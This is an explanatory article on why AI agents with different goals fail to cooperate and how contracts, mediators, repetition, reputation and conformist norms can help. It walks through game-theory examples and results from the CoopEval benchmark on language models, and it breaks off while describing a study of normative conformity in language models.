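# Cooperation among AI agents and the honest reporting of preferences

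## Why agents with different goals fail to cooperate

An LLM agent is a large language model that chooses actions, uses tools or exchanges messages in pursuit of a goal, usually one that a person or firm has set. Developers are building such agents for trading, shopping and negotiation, where an agent that serves one person has to deal with agents that serve others. Even when each agent does its own job well, all the people they serve can end up worse off than they needed to be. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a research field around this problem, to study how people and machines can find ways to improve their joint welfare.

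Suppose two research groups share a computing cluster, and each has an agent that schedules its jobs. Each agent can run its group's large jobs immediately or hold them until night. Waiting reduces the value its own group gets by 1 but spares the other group a slowdown worth 2. If both agents run their jobs immediately, each group gets 1. If both wait, each group loses 1 and gains 2, so it gets 2. If only one waits, its group gets 0 and the other group gets 3.

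| | Other agent waits (cooperates) | Other agent runs at once (defects) |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent waits (cooperates)** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent runs at once (defects)** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each cell gives the payoff of the agent on the left, then the other agent's payoff. A payoff is a number that measures how well an outcome serves an agent's goal. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cooperation among LLM agents, uses the same numbers.

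### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story that gave the game its name, in which two prisoners are each tempted to confess against the other. If the other agent waits, waiting yields 2 and running at once yields 3. If the other agent runs at once, waiting yields 0 and running at once yields 1. Defection yields one unit more either way, because an agent's own choice determines only whether its group loses one unit by waiting, while the benefit of 2 depends on the other agent's choice. Game theorists therefore say that defection strictly dominates cooperation.

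According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, this argument requires only that each player know its own payoffs. Neither player has to predict what the other will do, so better information about the other does not weaken the argument. Taking turns does not help either. The encyclopedia cites David Hume's example of two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. The farmer whose corn ripens first would have no reason to return help the next day. The other farmer foresees this and does not help, so both lose their harvests.

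A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because an agent that switches to waiting on its own drops from 1 to 0. If both agents wait, either can rise from 2 to 3 by defecting alone, and if only one waits, that agent can rise from 0 to 1 by defecting. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although both agents prefer the outcome in which both wait.

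Some philosophers dispute the dominance argument when the players are alike, and two AI agents may well run on the same model. Let *p* be the probability that the other agent makes the same choice. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2*p* and defecting one of *p* + 3(1 − *p*), so cooperating is better on average when *p* exceeds three quarters. The usual reply is that one agent's choice does not cause the other's, and that defecting still earns one unit more whatever the other has chosen. Both positions still have committed defenders. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent language models defect when they play such a game once, which is consistent with the dominance argument.

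The argument does not assume that agents are selfish. Payoffs stand for whatever an agent pursues, so two agents working for different charities could face the same payoff table. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish a "vertical" problem, getting a machine to serve the person it works for, from a "horizontal" problem between several parties whose preferences all count. Completely solving the vertical problem would not stop the two scheduling agents from defecting, because each defects in order to serve its group faithfully.

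The same structure appears in larger groups. In the three-player public goods game that Tewolde and colleagues used, the payoffs work as if each player held one unit and could put it into a pool, which grows by half before all three share it equally. Each unit contributed returns only half a unit to the player who contributed it. If all contribute, each ends with 1.5, and if none does, each ends with 1. A player that keeps its unit while the other two contribute ends with 2 and leaves them with 1 each. The same incentives are a common explanation for overgrazed pastures, the "tragedy of the commons" that Garrett Hardin made famous.

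### The stag hunt

Agents may also fail to cooperate because each doubts that the other will, even if neither is tempted to exploit the other. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can catch a hare alone. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) assigns a payoff of 4 to each hunter if they catch the stag, 3 to a hunter who goes for a hare, whatever the other does, and 0 to one who waits for the stag alone. A scheduling agent faces a similar choice when its group would gain from adopting a new file format if the other group adopted it too, but would otherwise waste the effort.

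| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The stag hunt has two equilibria, one in which both players hunt stag and one in which both hunt hare. Both players prefer the first, and neither wants to exploit a partner who hunts stag, but hunting stag is risky. It yields 4 if the other player also hunts stag and 0 otherwise, while hunting hare always yields 3. Hunting stag is therefore worthwhile only for a player who thinks the other is at least 75 percent likely to do the same. A player who has no idea what the other will do, and so puts the chance at one half, does better to hunt hare. Cooperation is harder in larger groups when everyone must take part. If an agent needs ten others to join, and each is independently 95 percent likely to do so, all ten will join only about 60 percent of the time.

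Skyrms also showed how repetition turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose that after every round there is a 60 percent chance of another, which makes 2.5 rounds on average, and that each agent follows one of two strategies. An agent playing "Trigger" cooperates until the other defects, then defects in every later round. An agent playing "Always Defect" defects in every round. With the scheduling agents' payoffs, which are one unit lower in every cell than Skyrms's, the expected totals for the agent on the left are as follows.

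| | Other plays Trigger | Other plays Always Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | 5 | 1.5 |
| **Always Defect** | 4.5 | 2.5 |

An agent that expects the other to play Trigger now does best to play Trigger too. Defecting would get it 3 once and 1 in each later round, which is worth less than 2 in every round. But an agent that expects Always Defect should defect, and one that is unsure which to expect should play Trigger only if it puts the chance that the other will play Trigger at two thirds or more. Repetition therefore removes the gain from defecting against Trigger, but each agent still needs enough trust in the other to cooperate. If the chance of another round falls below one half, defecting against Trigger is again the better choice.

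The right remedy depends on which game the agents are in. In a stag hunt, agents may need only reassurance that the others will cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, an agent with that reassurance learns only that it can get the payoff of 3 by defecting. Some critics, including the game theorist Ken Binmore, conclude that a true prisoner's dilemma has no cooperative solution and that the stag hunt is a better model of situations where cooperation is hard but possible. Advocates of each remedy described below can largely accept this, since they propose changing the game.

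### Private preferences

The tables above list both sides' payoffs, but actual agents have no such table. An agent may know what its own user wants, and it usually has to guess or ask what other users want. This hinders cooperation more than defection, because an agent needs to know everyone's payoffs to make a plan that serves everyone, but can defect knowing only its own.

Agents can fail to cooperate just because one doesn't know what the other wants, even if neither wishes the other harm. Dafoe and colleagues describe two researchers. The first cares about a particular problem and would like to work on it with the second, who is happy to work on either of two problems as long as they work together. If the second doesn't know which problem the first prefers, they may choose different problems and both be worse off. The first could prevent this by truthfully stating that preference.

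When agents' interests conflict, they may gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose that a computing cluster's administrator offers the only daytime slot to the group with the more urgent job and asks each group's agent to rate its job's urgency from one to ten. An agent whose job rates a three has a better chance of getting the slot if it answers ten. The other agent has the same incentive, so their answers don't show the administrator which job is more urgent. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) described the general problem when it awarded the economics prize for mechanism design, the study of rules for collective decisions. Information about preferences is scattered among many people, who may use what they know to further their own interests. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on the award, Leonid Hurwicz, who began the theory, defined a mechanism as a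 game in which participants send messages and a "pre-specified rule" turns those messages into an outcome. A mechanism is truthful if no participant can gain by misreporting its preferences, so the administrator's mechanism is not truthful.

Honest agents can also report preferences inaccurately. Dafoe and colleagues note that people may lack full access to their own preferences and often cannot state them completely. An agent may therefore misstate what its user wants without intending to.

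### Cheap talk and commitment

Agents may fail to settle these problems between themselves even if they can talk. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, examined messages that cost nothing, bind nobody and cannot be checked. They argued that such messages can be credible but do not reliably bring about an efficient outcome.

Their opening example concerns a firm that must give a new employee, Sally, either a demanding job or an easy one, when only Sally knows her own ability. If she would be happier in the job that suits her, she tells the truth and the firm can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, because it pays better, the firm learns nothing from her claim to high ability, since she would make it either way. In an intermediate case, of a kind that Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel had analysed, Sally would like to seem somewhat more able than she is. The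 firm can then believe vague claims but not precise ones, because moving up to the next vague claim would exaggerate her ability by more than she wants. In general, a speaker can convey more through talk when her interests are closer to the listener's.

Farrell and Rabin use two tests for statements about what a speaker intends to do. A message is self-committing if the speaker has reason to carry it out once the listener believes it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. In the prisoner's dilemma, the message "I will wait until tonight" fails both tests, because the speaker gains by breaking its word and wants to be believed whether or not the message is true. Even a listener that believed the message would have no reason to wait in return.

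Talk looks more promising in the stag hunt, but its value there is more disputed. "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, because a hunter who expects to be believed does best by hunting stag. The game theorist Robert Aumann still doubted that talk would help. In his version of the game, a hare hunter does slightly better if the other hunter goes after the stag, since that leaves less competition for hares. A hunter who plans to hunt hare therefore still wants the partner to hunt stag, and has a reason to lie. Farrell and Rabin took this objection seriously but suspected that talk would help a good deal anyway. The incentive to lie disappears with Skyrms's payoffs, because a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does.

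Unlike cheap talk, a commitment changes the speaker's later options or the payoffs from those options. If one scheduling agent binds itself to wait no matter what, the other gets 3 by defecting and 2 by waiting, so it defects. If the first agent binds itself to wait if and only if the other waits, the other gets 2 by waiting and 1 by defecting, so it waits. Dafoe and colleagues conclude that a conditional commitment is enough to solve the prisoner's dilemma, but an unconditional one is not. They add that conditional commitments are usually much harder for a single agent to construct, because it has to bind itself to a pattern of behaviour and not just to one act. Proposals for cooperation among agents therefore tend to add something from outside the pair, such as an enforcer, an audience or a different reward.

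### Three ways to change the game

Binding agreements change the consequences of agents' actions without changing their goals. A contract is an enforced agreement that moves payoff between agents according to what they do. If the two scheduling agents sign one under which a lone defector pays the other 2, then defecting against a cooperator yields 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector yields 2 instead of 0. Cooperation is then the better choice in both cases, as it would be with any payment above 1. A mediator, a third party with a published plan that acts for the agents who delegate their choice to it, can reach the same result. It waits for both agents if both delegate, and runs the jobs immediately for an agent that delegates alone. A contract requires verifiable actions, because an enforcer must be able to establish whether a large job ran at noon. A mediator takes the action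 itself, so it only has to know who delegated. Neither requires knowledge of an agent's reasoning, though whoever drafts the terms needs some idea of the payoffs to set the right amounts.

Norms are shared standards of conduct that agents follow, without a dedicated enforcer, because others do or because others penalise breaches. If the other users of the cluster reliably respond to a daytime job in a way that lowers the offender's payoff by more than 1, for instance by refusing it favours, the offender no longer gains by defecting. Agents must be able to see what was done and who did it, and they need a shared sense of what counts as a breach. The Cooperative AI Foundation's course unit *Cooperative Infrastructure* includes research in which agents see a history of all sanctions and each learns from it which behaviour the group approves. Nobody has to draw up terms in advance, which is convenient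 among strangers, but it also means nobody has checked whether the standard is a good one.

Prosocial reward changes the goals themselves, so that an agent gives weight to others' welfare as well as to its own payoff. Waiting lowers a scheduling agent's payoff by 1 and raises the other group's by 2, so an agent that values the other group's welfare at more than half its own will wait, whatever the other agent does and even if nobody is watching. Designers might build in that weight through training or instructions, or let agents reward one another for what they did. The reward has to track how satisfied others are, which is the hardest information to get because satisfaction is private. In practice the agent relies on what others report, or on approval such as a vote or a rating, which may differ from their welfare. Tewolde and colleagues also note that prosocial prompting and fine-tuning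 depend on users or providers choosing to apply them. A user who declines can send a selfish agent, which gets a payoff of 3 against a prosocial one.

These answers are mostly compatible. Centralised arrangements such as contracts need a body with enough control over the agents' environment to set the rules, and the Cooperative AI Foundation cautions that such a body may not exist or may not care to promote cooperation. Even without setting the rules, a government or a platform can make norms workable by issuing verifiable identities to agents, so that peers can shun those that have a bad record or decline to identify themselves. One kind of arrangement can also turn into another. In an example from Dafoe and colleagues, users of a file-sharing network may begin by refusing files to people who share none, and the network's operators can later build this into the system by limiting the service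 that non-sharers receive.

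## The case for binding agreements

Platform operators usually have little control over the goals of the AI agents that meet on their platforms, because the agents come from different developers and serve different users. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, argues that designers should therefore change the interaction and leave the agents' goals alone. He doubts that better reasoning will make agents cooperate, and cites two studies from 2025. Li and Shirado found that models optimised for reasoning cooperate less in social dilemmas, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that reasoning models become free-riders in repeated public goods games. He also doubts that agents instructed to sacrifice their own payoff would keep doing so under strong pressure to maximise it.

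A cooperation mechanism is a change to the rules of an interaction that makes cooperation serve each agent's own interest. Tewolde and colleagues add two conditions. Agents must remain free to act as they could before, and the mechanism may not bring in payoff from outside, so a government subsidy for cooperators would not count. Cheap talk and a third party that only recommends actions both meet these conditions but leave defection dominant, so neither is a cooperation mechanism by their definition.

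### Two worked examples

Suppose the contract between the two scheduling agents makes a lone defector pay the other an amount *t*. If both run at once, neither pays.

| | Other agent waits | Other agent runs at once |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent waits** | 2, 2 | *t*, 3 − *t* |
| **Agent runs at once** | 3 − *t*, *t* | 1, 1 |

If the other agent waits, waiting yields 2 and running at once yields 3 − *t*. If the other agent runs at once, waiting yields *t* and running at once yields 1. Waiting yields *t* − 1 more in both cases, so it is the better choice whenever *t* is above 1. Both agents then wait, and neither pays anything. If *t* is 1, each agent is indifferent and every combination of choices is an equilibrium.

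Both agents also have a reason to sign. Without the contract they would both defect and get 1 each, and with it they get 2 each. If the contract takes effect only when both sign, an agent that signs loses nothing if the other refuses.

The payment can be smaller in a larger group. In the three-player public goods game, contributing leaves a player half a unit worse off than not contributing. If each contributor can collect a little over a quarter of a unit from each of the other two players, contributing becomes the better choice for everyone. The payments cancel when all three contribute.

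Each scheduling agent has a third option, delegating to the mediator. The mediator waits if both agents delegate. If only one does, it runs that agent's jobs at once.

| | Other delegates | Other waits | Other runs at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent delegates** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Agent waits** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent runs at once** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Delegating always yields more than waiting. Compared with running at once, it yields the same if the other agent does not delegate, and 2 instead of 1 if the other does. An agent can therefore choose to delegate without trusting the other. It does need to know the mediator's plan, because a mediator that waited on behalf of a lone delegator would leave that agent with 0 if the other ran at once.

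Once the contract is in force with *t* above 1, mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. It remains one with the mediator, because an agent that expects the other to run its jobs at once gets 1 whether it delegates or not.

### Contracts among learning agents

Most real interactions involve more than one choice, and agents may have to learn the consequences of their actions. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies contracts between agents trained by reinforcement learning, who learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as they can. One of its test environments, Cleanup, is a grid with an orchard and a river. Agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only while the river is clean enough. Cleaning the river earns nothing, so self-interested agents eat apples instead, the river fills with waste and the apples stop growing.

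Christoffersen and colleagues let agents agree on payments. In Cleanup, an agent can offer to pay another for each piece of waste it removes, and both gain if the extra apples are worth more than the payment. Two earlier remedies do not work well here. Letting agents reward each other at any time doesn't change which outcomes are equilibria, because an agent that already has what it wanted has no reason to give. Letting agents commit to particular actions fails because no agent would agree to clean for no reward.

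One agent, always the same one, first proposes a contract that specifies how much reward moves between agents for each combination of situation and actions. The contract may also include a one-off payment on signing. Transfers must sum to zero, so a contract only redistributes reward. If every other agent accepts, the contract holds for the rest of the game. Otherwise, they all play the original game.

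Christoffersen and colleagues proved that every subgame-perfect equilibrium of this extended game maximises the agents' total reward. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which every agent's plan remains a best response from any later point in the game, so no agent relies on a threat it would not carry out. In their proof, the other agents reject any contract that leaves them worse off than the original game, so the proposer can get at most the highest possible total minus what the others would have got without a contract. It can reach that limit with a contract that fines any departure from the best joint plan heavily enough to prevent it and sets signing fees that take the others' gains. Since the proposer's share is largest when the total is largest, it proposes a contract that maximises the total.

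For the scheduling agents, the total payoff is 4 if both wait, and the agent that receives the proposal would get 1 without a contract. The proposer can charge a signing fee of 1 and end with 3, while the other still gets 1. If the other refused because it gained nothing, the proposer could persuade it with a slightly lower fee. The outcome is efficient, but the proposer keeps all or nearly all the benefit.

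The result depends on several conditions. All agents must observe the full state of the game, and the available contracts must be varied enough to fine any deviation by as much as an agent could earn in the whole game. The contract also has to identify who deviated. If the next state always reveals this, the contract can depend on states alone, which makes it much simpler. Finally, only one agent may make proposals. Christoffersen and colleagues give an example in which two agents take turns proposing, and the first has reason to accept a bad outcome early to improve its position later. They note that a designer who wants a fairer division has to limit the size of transfers, which may reduce total reward.

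Even if good contracts exist, agents have to learn to find them. When Christoffersen and colleagues trained agents with a standard algorithm, the agents did well in simple games but often fell short in harder ones. This is probably because agents early in training have not yet learned how to behave under a given contract, so a good contract can look worthless and the proposer stops offering it. In their alternative, Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA), agents first practise under randomly drawn contracts and learn what each is worth to them. The trainer then freezes that behaviour and trains the agents only to propose, accept and reject contracts.

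They tested groups of two, four and eight agents in five environments. Two were single-move games, a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. The others were Cleanup, an apple-picking game called Harvest in which overeating slows regrowth, and a traffic game in which cars hold up an ambulance at a merge. For every time step of delay, the ambulance loses 100 and each car loses only 1, so the ambulance can compensate the cars for letting it through and still be better off. For comparison, they also trained agents separately, agents that could give gifts, and a single controller that ran all the agents to maximize their total reward.

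In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts reached the best possible total at every group size, while agents trained separately or with gifts got stuck at poor outcomes. In the three longer games, MOCA matched or beat the single controller in almost every case. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where separately trained agents did best because the grid was large enough that they hardly interfered with each other. MOCA also did worse than ordinary training with contracts in the larger public goods games.

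Beating the single controller is weak evidence for contracts, because the controller often failed to learn the best plan. It could in principle do anything the separate agents do, but its number of possible joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. A more serious limitation is that the researchers designed each type of contract by hand and let the agents choose only one number. In Harvest, for example, the contract penalised eating an apple with fewer than four others nearby, so someone who already understood the dilemma had done much of the drafting. Christoffersen and colleagues leave finding useful contract terms automatically to future work.

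### Why acceptance matters

Letting each agent make binding promises without anyone else's consent can fail, even though it might seem simpler than asking for consent and an offer of money seems unobjectionable. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, working paper 2000, journal version 2005) shows that this can happen even under ideal conditions: all players know all payoffs, contracting is free, and a court can see what everyone did and enforce every promise. In the paper's model, players simultaneously promise payments that depend on the actions taken, and then they play the game.

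Many economists had expected such players to reach an efficient outcome, an idea that goes back to Ronald Coase. If my action would benefit you by more than it costs me, you can pay me an amount in between, and we both gain. Jackson and Wilkie found that this reasoning fails when several players act and make promises at once, because each uses its promises to change the game in its own favour.

In their example, two people can each contribute one unit to a public good at a cost of 5. The first unit is worth 4 to each of them and the second is worth 3. If both contribute, each ends with 2. If only one contributes, that person ends with −1 and the other with 4. If neither contributes, both get 0. One person can do better than joint contribution by not contributing and promising the other slightly more than 1 to contribute alone. The payment covers the other's loss and leaves the first person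 with almost 3. She can make her refusal to contribute credible by promising the other large payments if she does contribute. Their combined payoff falls from 4 to 3, and since the other person has the same temptation, an agreement to contribute together is unstable. This danger depends on the payoffs. With the scheduling agents' payoffs, the manoeuvre only breaks even, because paying the other 1 to wait while running one's own jobs leaves 2, the same as mutual waiting.

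Promises can also lead to an inefficient outcome in a game that had an efficient equilibrium without them. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) illustrate this in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* with a version of chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver swerves** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
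| **First driver goes straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The highest total payoff is 3, when the first driver swerves and the second goes straight, and this outcome is an equilibrium. But the first driver can promise to pay the second 20 if it happens. Swerving would then leave the first driver with −19, which is worse than a crash, so he will go straight whatever the second driver does. The promise looks generous but works as a threat, because the second driver now has to swerve. The first driver gets 2 instead of 1 and never pays the 20, while the total drops to 2.

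*Two-player preplay negotiation games with conditional offers* (2013) summarises Jackson and Wilkie's general test for two players. An equilibrium of the original game survives only if it gives each player more than their "solo payoff", roughly what that player could secure if only that player could make promises. The first driver's solo payoff is 2, so an equilibrium that gives him 1 does not survive.

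A right of refusal removes this threat. Suppose that after all promises are public, each player can vote to void them all and return to the original game. The second driver would void the promise of 20. Geffner and colleagues show that with such a vote, players can reach any division of the highest total that leaves everyone better off than some equilibrium of the original game.

Geffner and colleagues also found a substitute for cases where players cannot cancel one another's binding promises. Players make promises in small steps, with a cap on each step, and continue only while everyone agrees. In one example, two players are stuck at 0 each, although another outcome would give the first 10 and the second −3. At each step, the first player promises the second one more unit if they reach that outcome, and after six steps the split is 4 and 3. If either player tries anything else, both stop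 and fall back to 0. The cap keeps each step too small to overturn that fallback. The method works for nearly all games with finitely many choices, but the researchers acknowledge that players may not find this equilibrium even though it exists.

### Testing the mechanisms on language models

Tewolde and colleagues built *CoopEval* to compare contracts and mediators with two more familiar mechanisms, repetition and reputation. They first proved that if every player strictly prefers some outcome of a game to a Nash equilibrium, each of the four mechanisms has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with that outcome's payoffs. For repetition and reputation, this requires a high enough chance of another round, and reputation also requires detailed records.

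In each proof, everyone plays their part in the better outcome, and if anyone deviates, everyone falls back on the original equilibrium. In repeated games, this is the Trigger strategy from Skyrms's example. With contracts and mediators, all players propose the same good plan, vote only for it, and defect if it isn't adopted.

Reputation is more complicated because agents change partners every round. An agent needs to punish defectors without looking like a defector itself. The proof therefore uses a rule under which an agent loses its good standing if it defects against a partner in good standing, but not if it defects against one in bad standing. To apply this rule, an agent has to know whom its partner faced in the past, and whom those agents had faced before that. If agents see only their partner's own record, a Nash equilibrium can be guaranteed but not a subgame-perfect one, because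 the punishments may no longer be worth carrying out.

They then ran the mechanisms with six models from 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points and hid the names of the games. The four dilemmas were the prisoner's dilemma, the three-player public goods game, the traveller's dilemma and the trust game. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5, and whoever asks less gains at the other's expense, so rational sellers undercut each other down to 2. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

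For contracts and mediators, each agent drafted a proposal and then voted for all the proposals it approved of. The proposal with the most votes went forward. A contract took effect only if every agent accepted it, but each agent decided for itself whether to delegate to the winning mediator. The repeated games had an 80 percent chance of continuing after each round, and agents saw the last three rounds. The researchers ran every combination of models three times, for more than 50,000 decisions in all.

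To compare games, they rescaled the payoffs so that 0 is the result if everyone defects and 1 is the result if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Mean score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record | 0.321 | not calculated |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records too | 0.227 | not calculated |
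| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

With no mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Contracts recovered about 80 percent of the possible gain from cooperation, and mediation about 70 percent. The order of the top three mechanisms is uncertain because their reported margins of error overlap (0.037 for contracts, 0.082 for mediation and 0.141 for repetition).

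The results behind these averages also differed widely between games. Repetition recovered 77 percent of the possible gain in the prisoner's dilemma but only 33 percent in the public goods game, where an agent cannot punish one free-rider without also hurting the third player. Contracts recovered 84 and 88 percent in the same two games. Reputation with the partner's own record recovered 67 percent in the trust game but only 4 percent in the traveller's dilemma.

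Since the theorem covers all these mechanisms, the differences must come from how well the models use them. Tewolde suggests that some mechanisms are easier to understand. A contract states the new payoffs, and a mediator reduces the decision to whether to delegate. With reputation, an agent has to guess the partner's next move from a record of past behaviour and decide how to respond. Two findings support this explanation. The models did worse with fuller records, although the theorem requires them, and their written reasoning mentioned uncertainty about others' intentions in 58 percent of reputation decisions, far more than under any other mechanism. The models were also poor at rewarding good behaviour, cooperating less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record.

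Some models could not draft a good agreement, but one good draft was usually enough. In the public goods game, 94 percent of proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as not contributing, whatever the others did. In the harder trust game, most models' contracts made cooperation stable only 50 to 67 percent of the time. In most settings, at least one proposal won everyone's approval in 70 to 90 percent of cases. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when the winning mediator was good, which helps explain why mediation scored below contracts.

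Contracts also shifted payoff between models, sometimes undesirably. In the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 units under contracts, less than the 1 it would have kept if nobody had contributed. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 it would have received if everyone had contributed. These averages varied widely between runs, but Tewolde and colleagues also observed that Claude was sometimes too generous. An agreement can therefore produce a high total payoff and still serve one agent's user badly.

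### Selection among agents

The second column of scores shows what would happen if users kept switching to the agents that earn most. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in which higher-scoring types become a larger share of the population. They started the six models with equal shares and updated the shares 1,000 times.

The scheduling agents show why a contract can reverse the direction of selection. Without a contract, an agent that always defects gets one unit more than an agent that always cooperates, whoever its partner is. Defectors therefore spread, and the average payoff falls towards 1. Under a contract with a payment of 1.5, the cooperator gets half a unit more than the defector against any partner, so cooperators spread and the average rises towards 2.

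The language models followed the same pattern. Without a mechanism, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, and the score fell from 0.072 to 0.021. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the score rose to between 0.992 and 1. Repetition achieved this without an enforcer or third party. The researchers could not run the simulation for reputation, because agents there meet a changing mix of partners and a pairing of two models has no score of its own.

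Selection in this simulation changes only how common each of the six models is. The models don't learn, and no new strategy can appear. The near-perfect scores mean the models that earned most under these mechanisms also cooperated with one another, while weaker models such as GPT-4o became less common. The scores don't show whether someone could build an agent to exploit the mechanisms. Tewolde lists tests against deceptive and exploitative agents as work in progress.

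### What binding agreements take for granted

The theorem behind *CoopEval* guarantees that a good equilibrium exists but does not rule out bad ones. Under all four mechanisms, everyone defecting throughout and rejecting any contract is still an equilibrium, so agents need some reason to expect that others will take part. Christoffersen and colleagues avoid this problem by giving one agent the sole right to propose contracts, which also lets that agent keep the whole gain.

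The larger assumption is that agreements will be enforced. In both sets of experiments the software changes the agents' scores directly, so an agent cannot refuse a transfer. A real platform would have to establish who did what and collect the money, or agents could break their promises. The agreement also has to cover the situation that arises, and the fact that contracts can be incomplete is a main argument for giving agents some concern for others. Program equilibrium might bind agents without an outside enforcer, but only if they can read one another's code. Some benefits also cannot be transferred. Tewolde and colleagues mention an item to which its owner is emotionally attached, which would be worth much less to anyone else.

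Whoever drafts a contract also needs to know something about the agents' payoffs. Suppose one scheduling agent sometimes has a job so urgent that its group would lose 3 by waiting, instead of the usual 1. Running that job at once is best overall, since the other group loses only 2. If the agent must make a payment equal to that harm, it will run the job at once only if waiting would lose its group more than 2, and nobody has to ask it how urgent the job is. But somebody has to know that the harm is 2, and the group that suffers it would gain by claiming more. *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026) notes that earlier work on side payments assumes that players know one another's payoffs, and proposes a way for them to learn suitable payments by interacting.

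The games in *CoopEval* avoid this difficulty because every agent sees all the payoffs, and each game has only two or three players with a few choices. This simplicity may have favoured contracts in particular. In the stag hunt, which the researchers ran as an extra check, contracts were the only mechanism that failed to solve the problem for GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may become too complicated for weaker models in more complex settings.

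Agents that can make binding agreements can also use them against outsiders. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers do better if both keep their prices high, but their customers, who have no payoff in the game, would pay more. Tewolde and colleagues warn that the same mechanisms could support such collusion, so a high cooperation score is good only if outsiders are not worse off.

Tewolde cautions that the scores do not rank whole families of mechanisms, because the benchmark includes only one or two versions of each. Contracts and mediators may have succeeded in large part because a vote selected a single proposal. Under reputation, agents saw one another's records but had no comparable way to agree on which past actions should count as good or bad. A version with a shared standard might do considerably better.

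## The case for following peers and shared norms

A contract needs someone to draft it, agents willing to sign it and an enforcer who can check what they did. That effort can be worthwhile for two scheduling agents that share a cluster for months. But 1,000 agents form 499,500 possible pairs, and many will meet only once, over something no drafter foresaw. People in large groups mostly handle such encounters with unwritten standards, such as queueing, and advocates of norms expect AI agents will have to do the same. *Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) argues that explicit rules are more precise, while norms cover more situations and can change through ordinary interaction, without renegotiation. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) lists cooperation with unfamiliar partners as a central challenge, partly because strangers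 may follow different conventions.

Agents can come to follow a norm by copying what most others do, or by avoiding what others penalise. Copying alone can spread cooperation, but agents would still gain by defecting. Penalties can remove that gain, though someone has to impose them.

### Copying the majority

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled conformist copying in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). Let *p* be the share of a large group that cooperates. In a simple version of the model, each agent observes three others at random in every round and adopts a behaviour it sees. An agent with no bias towards the majority copies one of the three at random, so if two of them cooperate, it cooperates with a probability of two thirds. A conformist agent raises that probability by *D*/3. If only one of the three cooperates, it lowers the probability from one third by the same amount.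 Averaging over all possible samples gives the share that cooperates in the next round:

*p*′ = *p* + *D p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)

*D* measures the strength of conformity, from 0 for an agent with no bias to 1 for one that always follows the majority of its sample. The last factor is positive when more than half the group cooperates and negative when less than half does. With *D* = 0.5, a cooperating share of 0.6 rises to 0.624 in one round, and a share of 0.4 falls to 0.376. After eight rounds, the first share is above 0.9 and the second is below 0.1.

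The formula contains no payoffs, so copying amplifies whichever behaviour is more common at the start and can spread cheating as easily as cooperation. In a stag hunt, copying may be all a group needs, because once enough hunters go for the stag, joining them is each hunter's best choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agent still gets one unit more by defecting, even when 90 percent of the group cooperates. Copying sustains cooperation there only among agents that follow the majority even when doing so lowers their own payoff.

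### Conformity for information and for acceptance

Agents may copy their peers because the peers seem to know something, or because the agents want to be accepted. The psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard drew this distinction in 1955, calling the first informational influence and the second normative influence. An agent that copies for information is likely to do so even in private, and to stop if it learns that its peers are no better informed than it is. An agent that wants acceptance is likely to conform mainly when others can see its choice.

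Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, tested language models for the second kind of conformity. A language model may not want acceptance in any ordinary sense, but researchers can check whether it conforms more when others can see its choice. They told each model it was in a meeting of 20 participants voting on whether to display bananas or apples in a room. The prompt gave the model a private preference for one fruit, then reported that several peers preferred the other. Neither fruit was the right answer, so peers' opinions carried little information. The researchers varied whether the ballot was secret or showed each voter's name to the group, and ran each condition 120 times.

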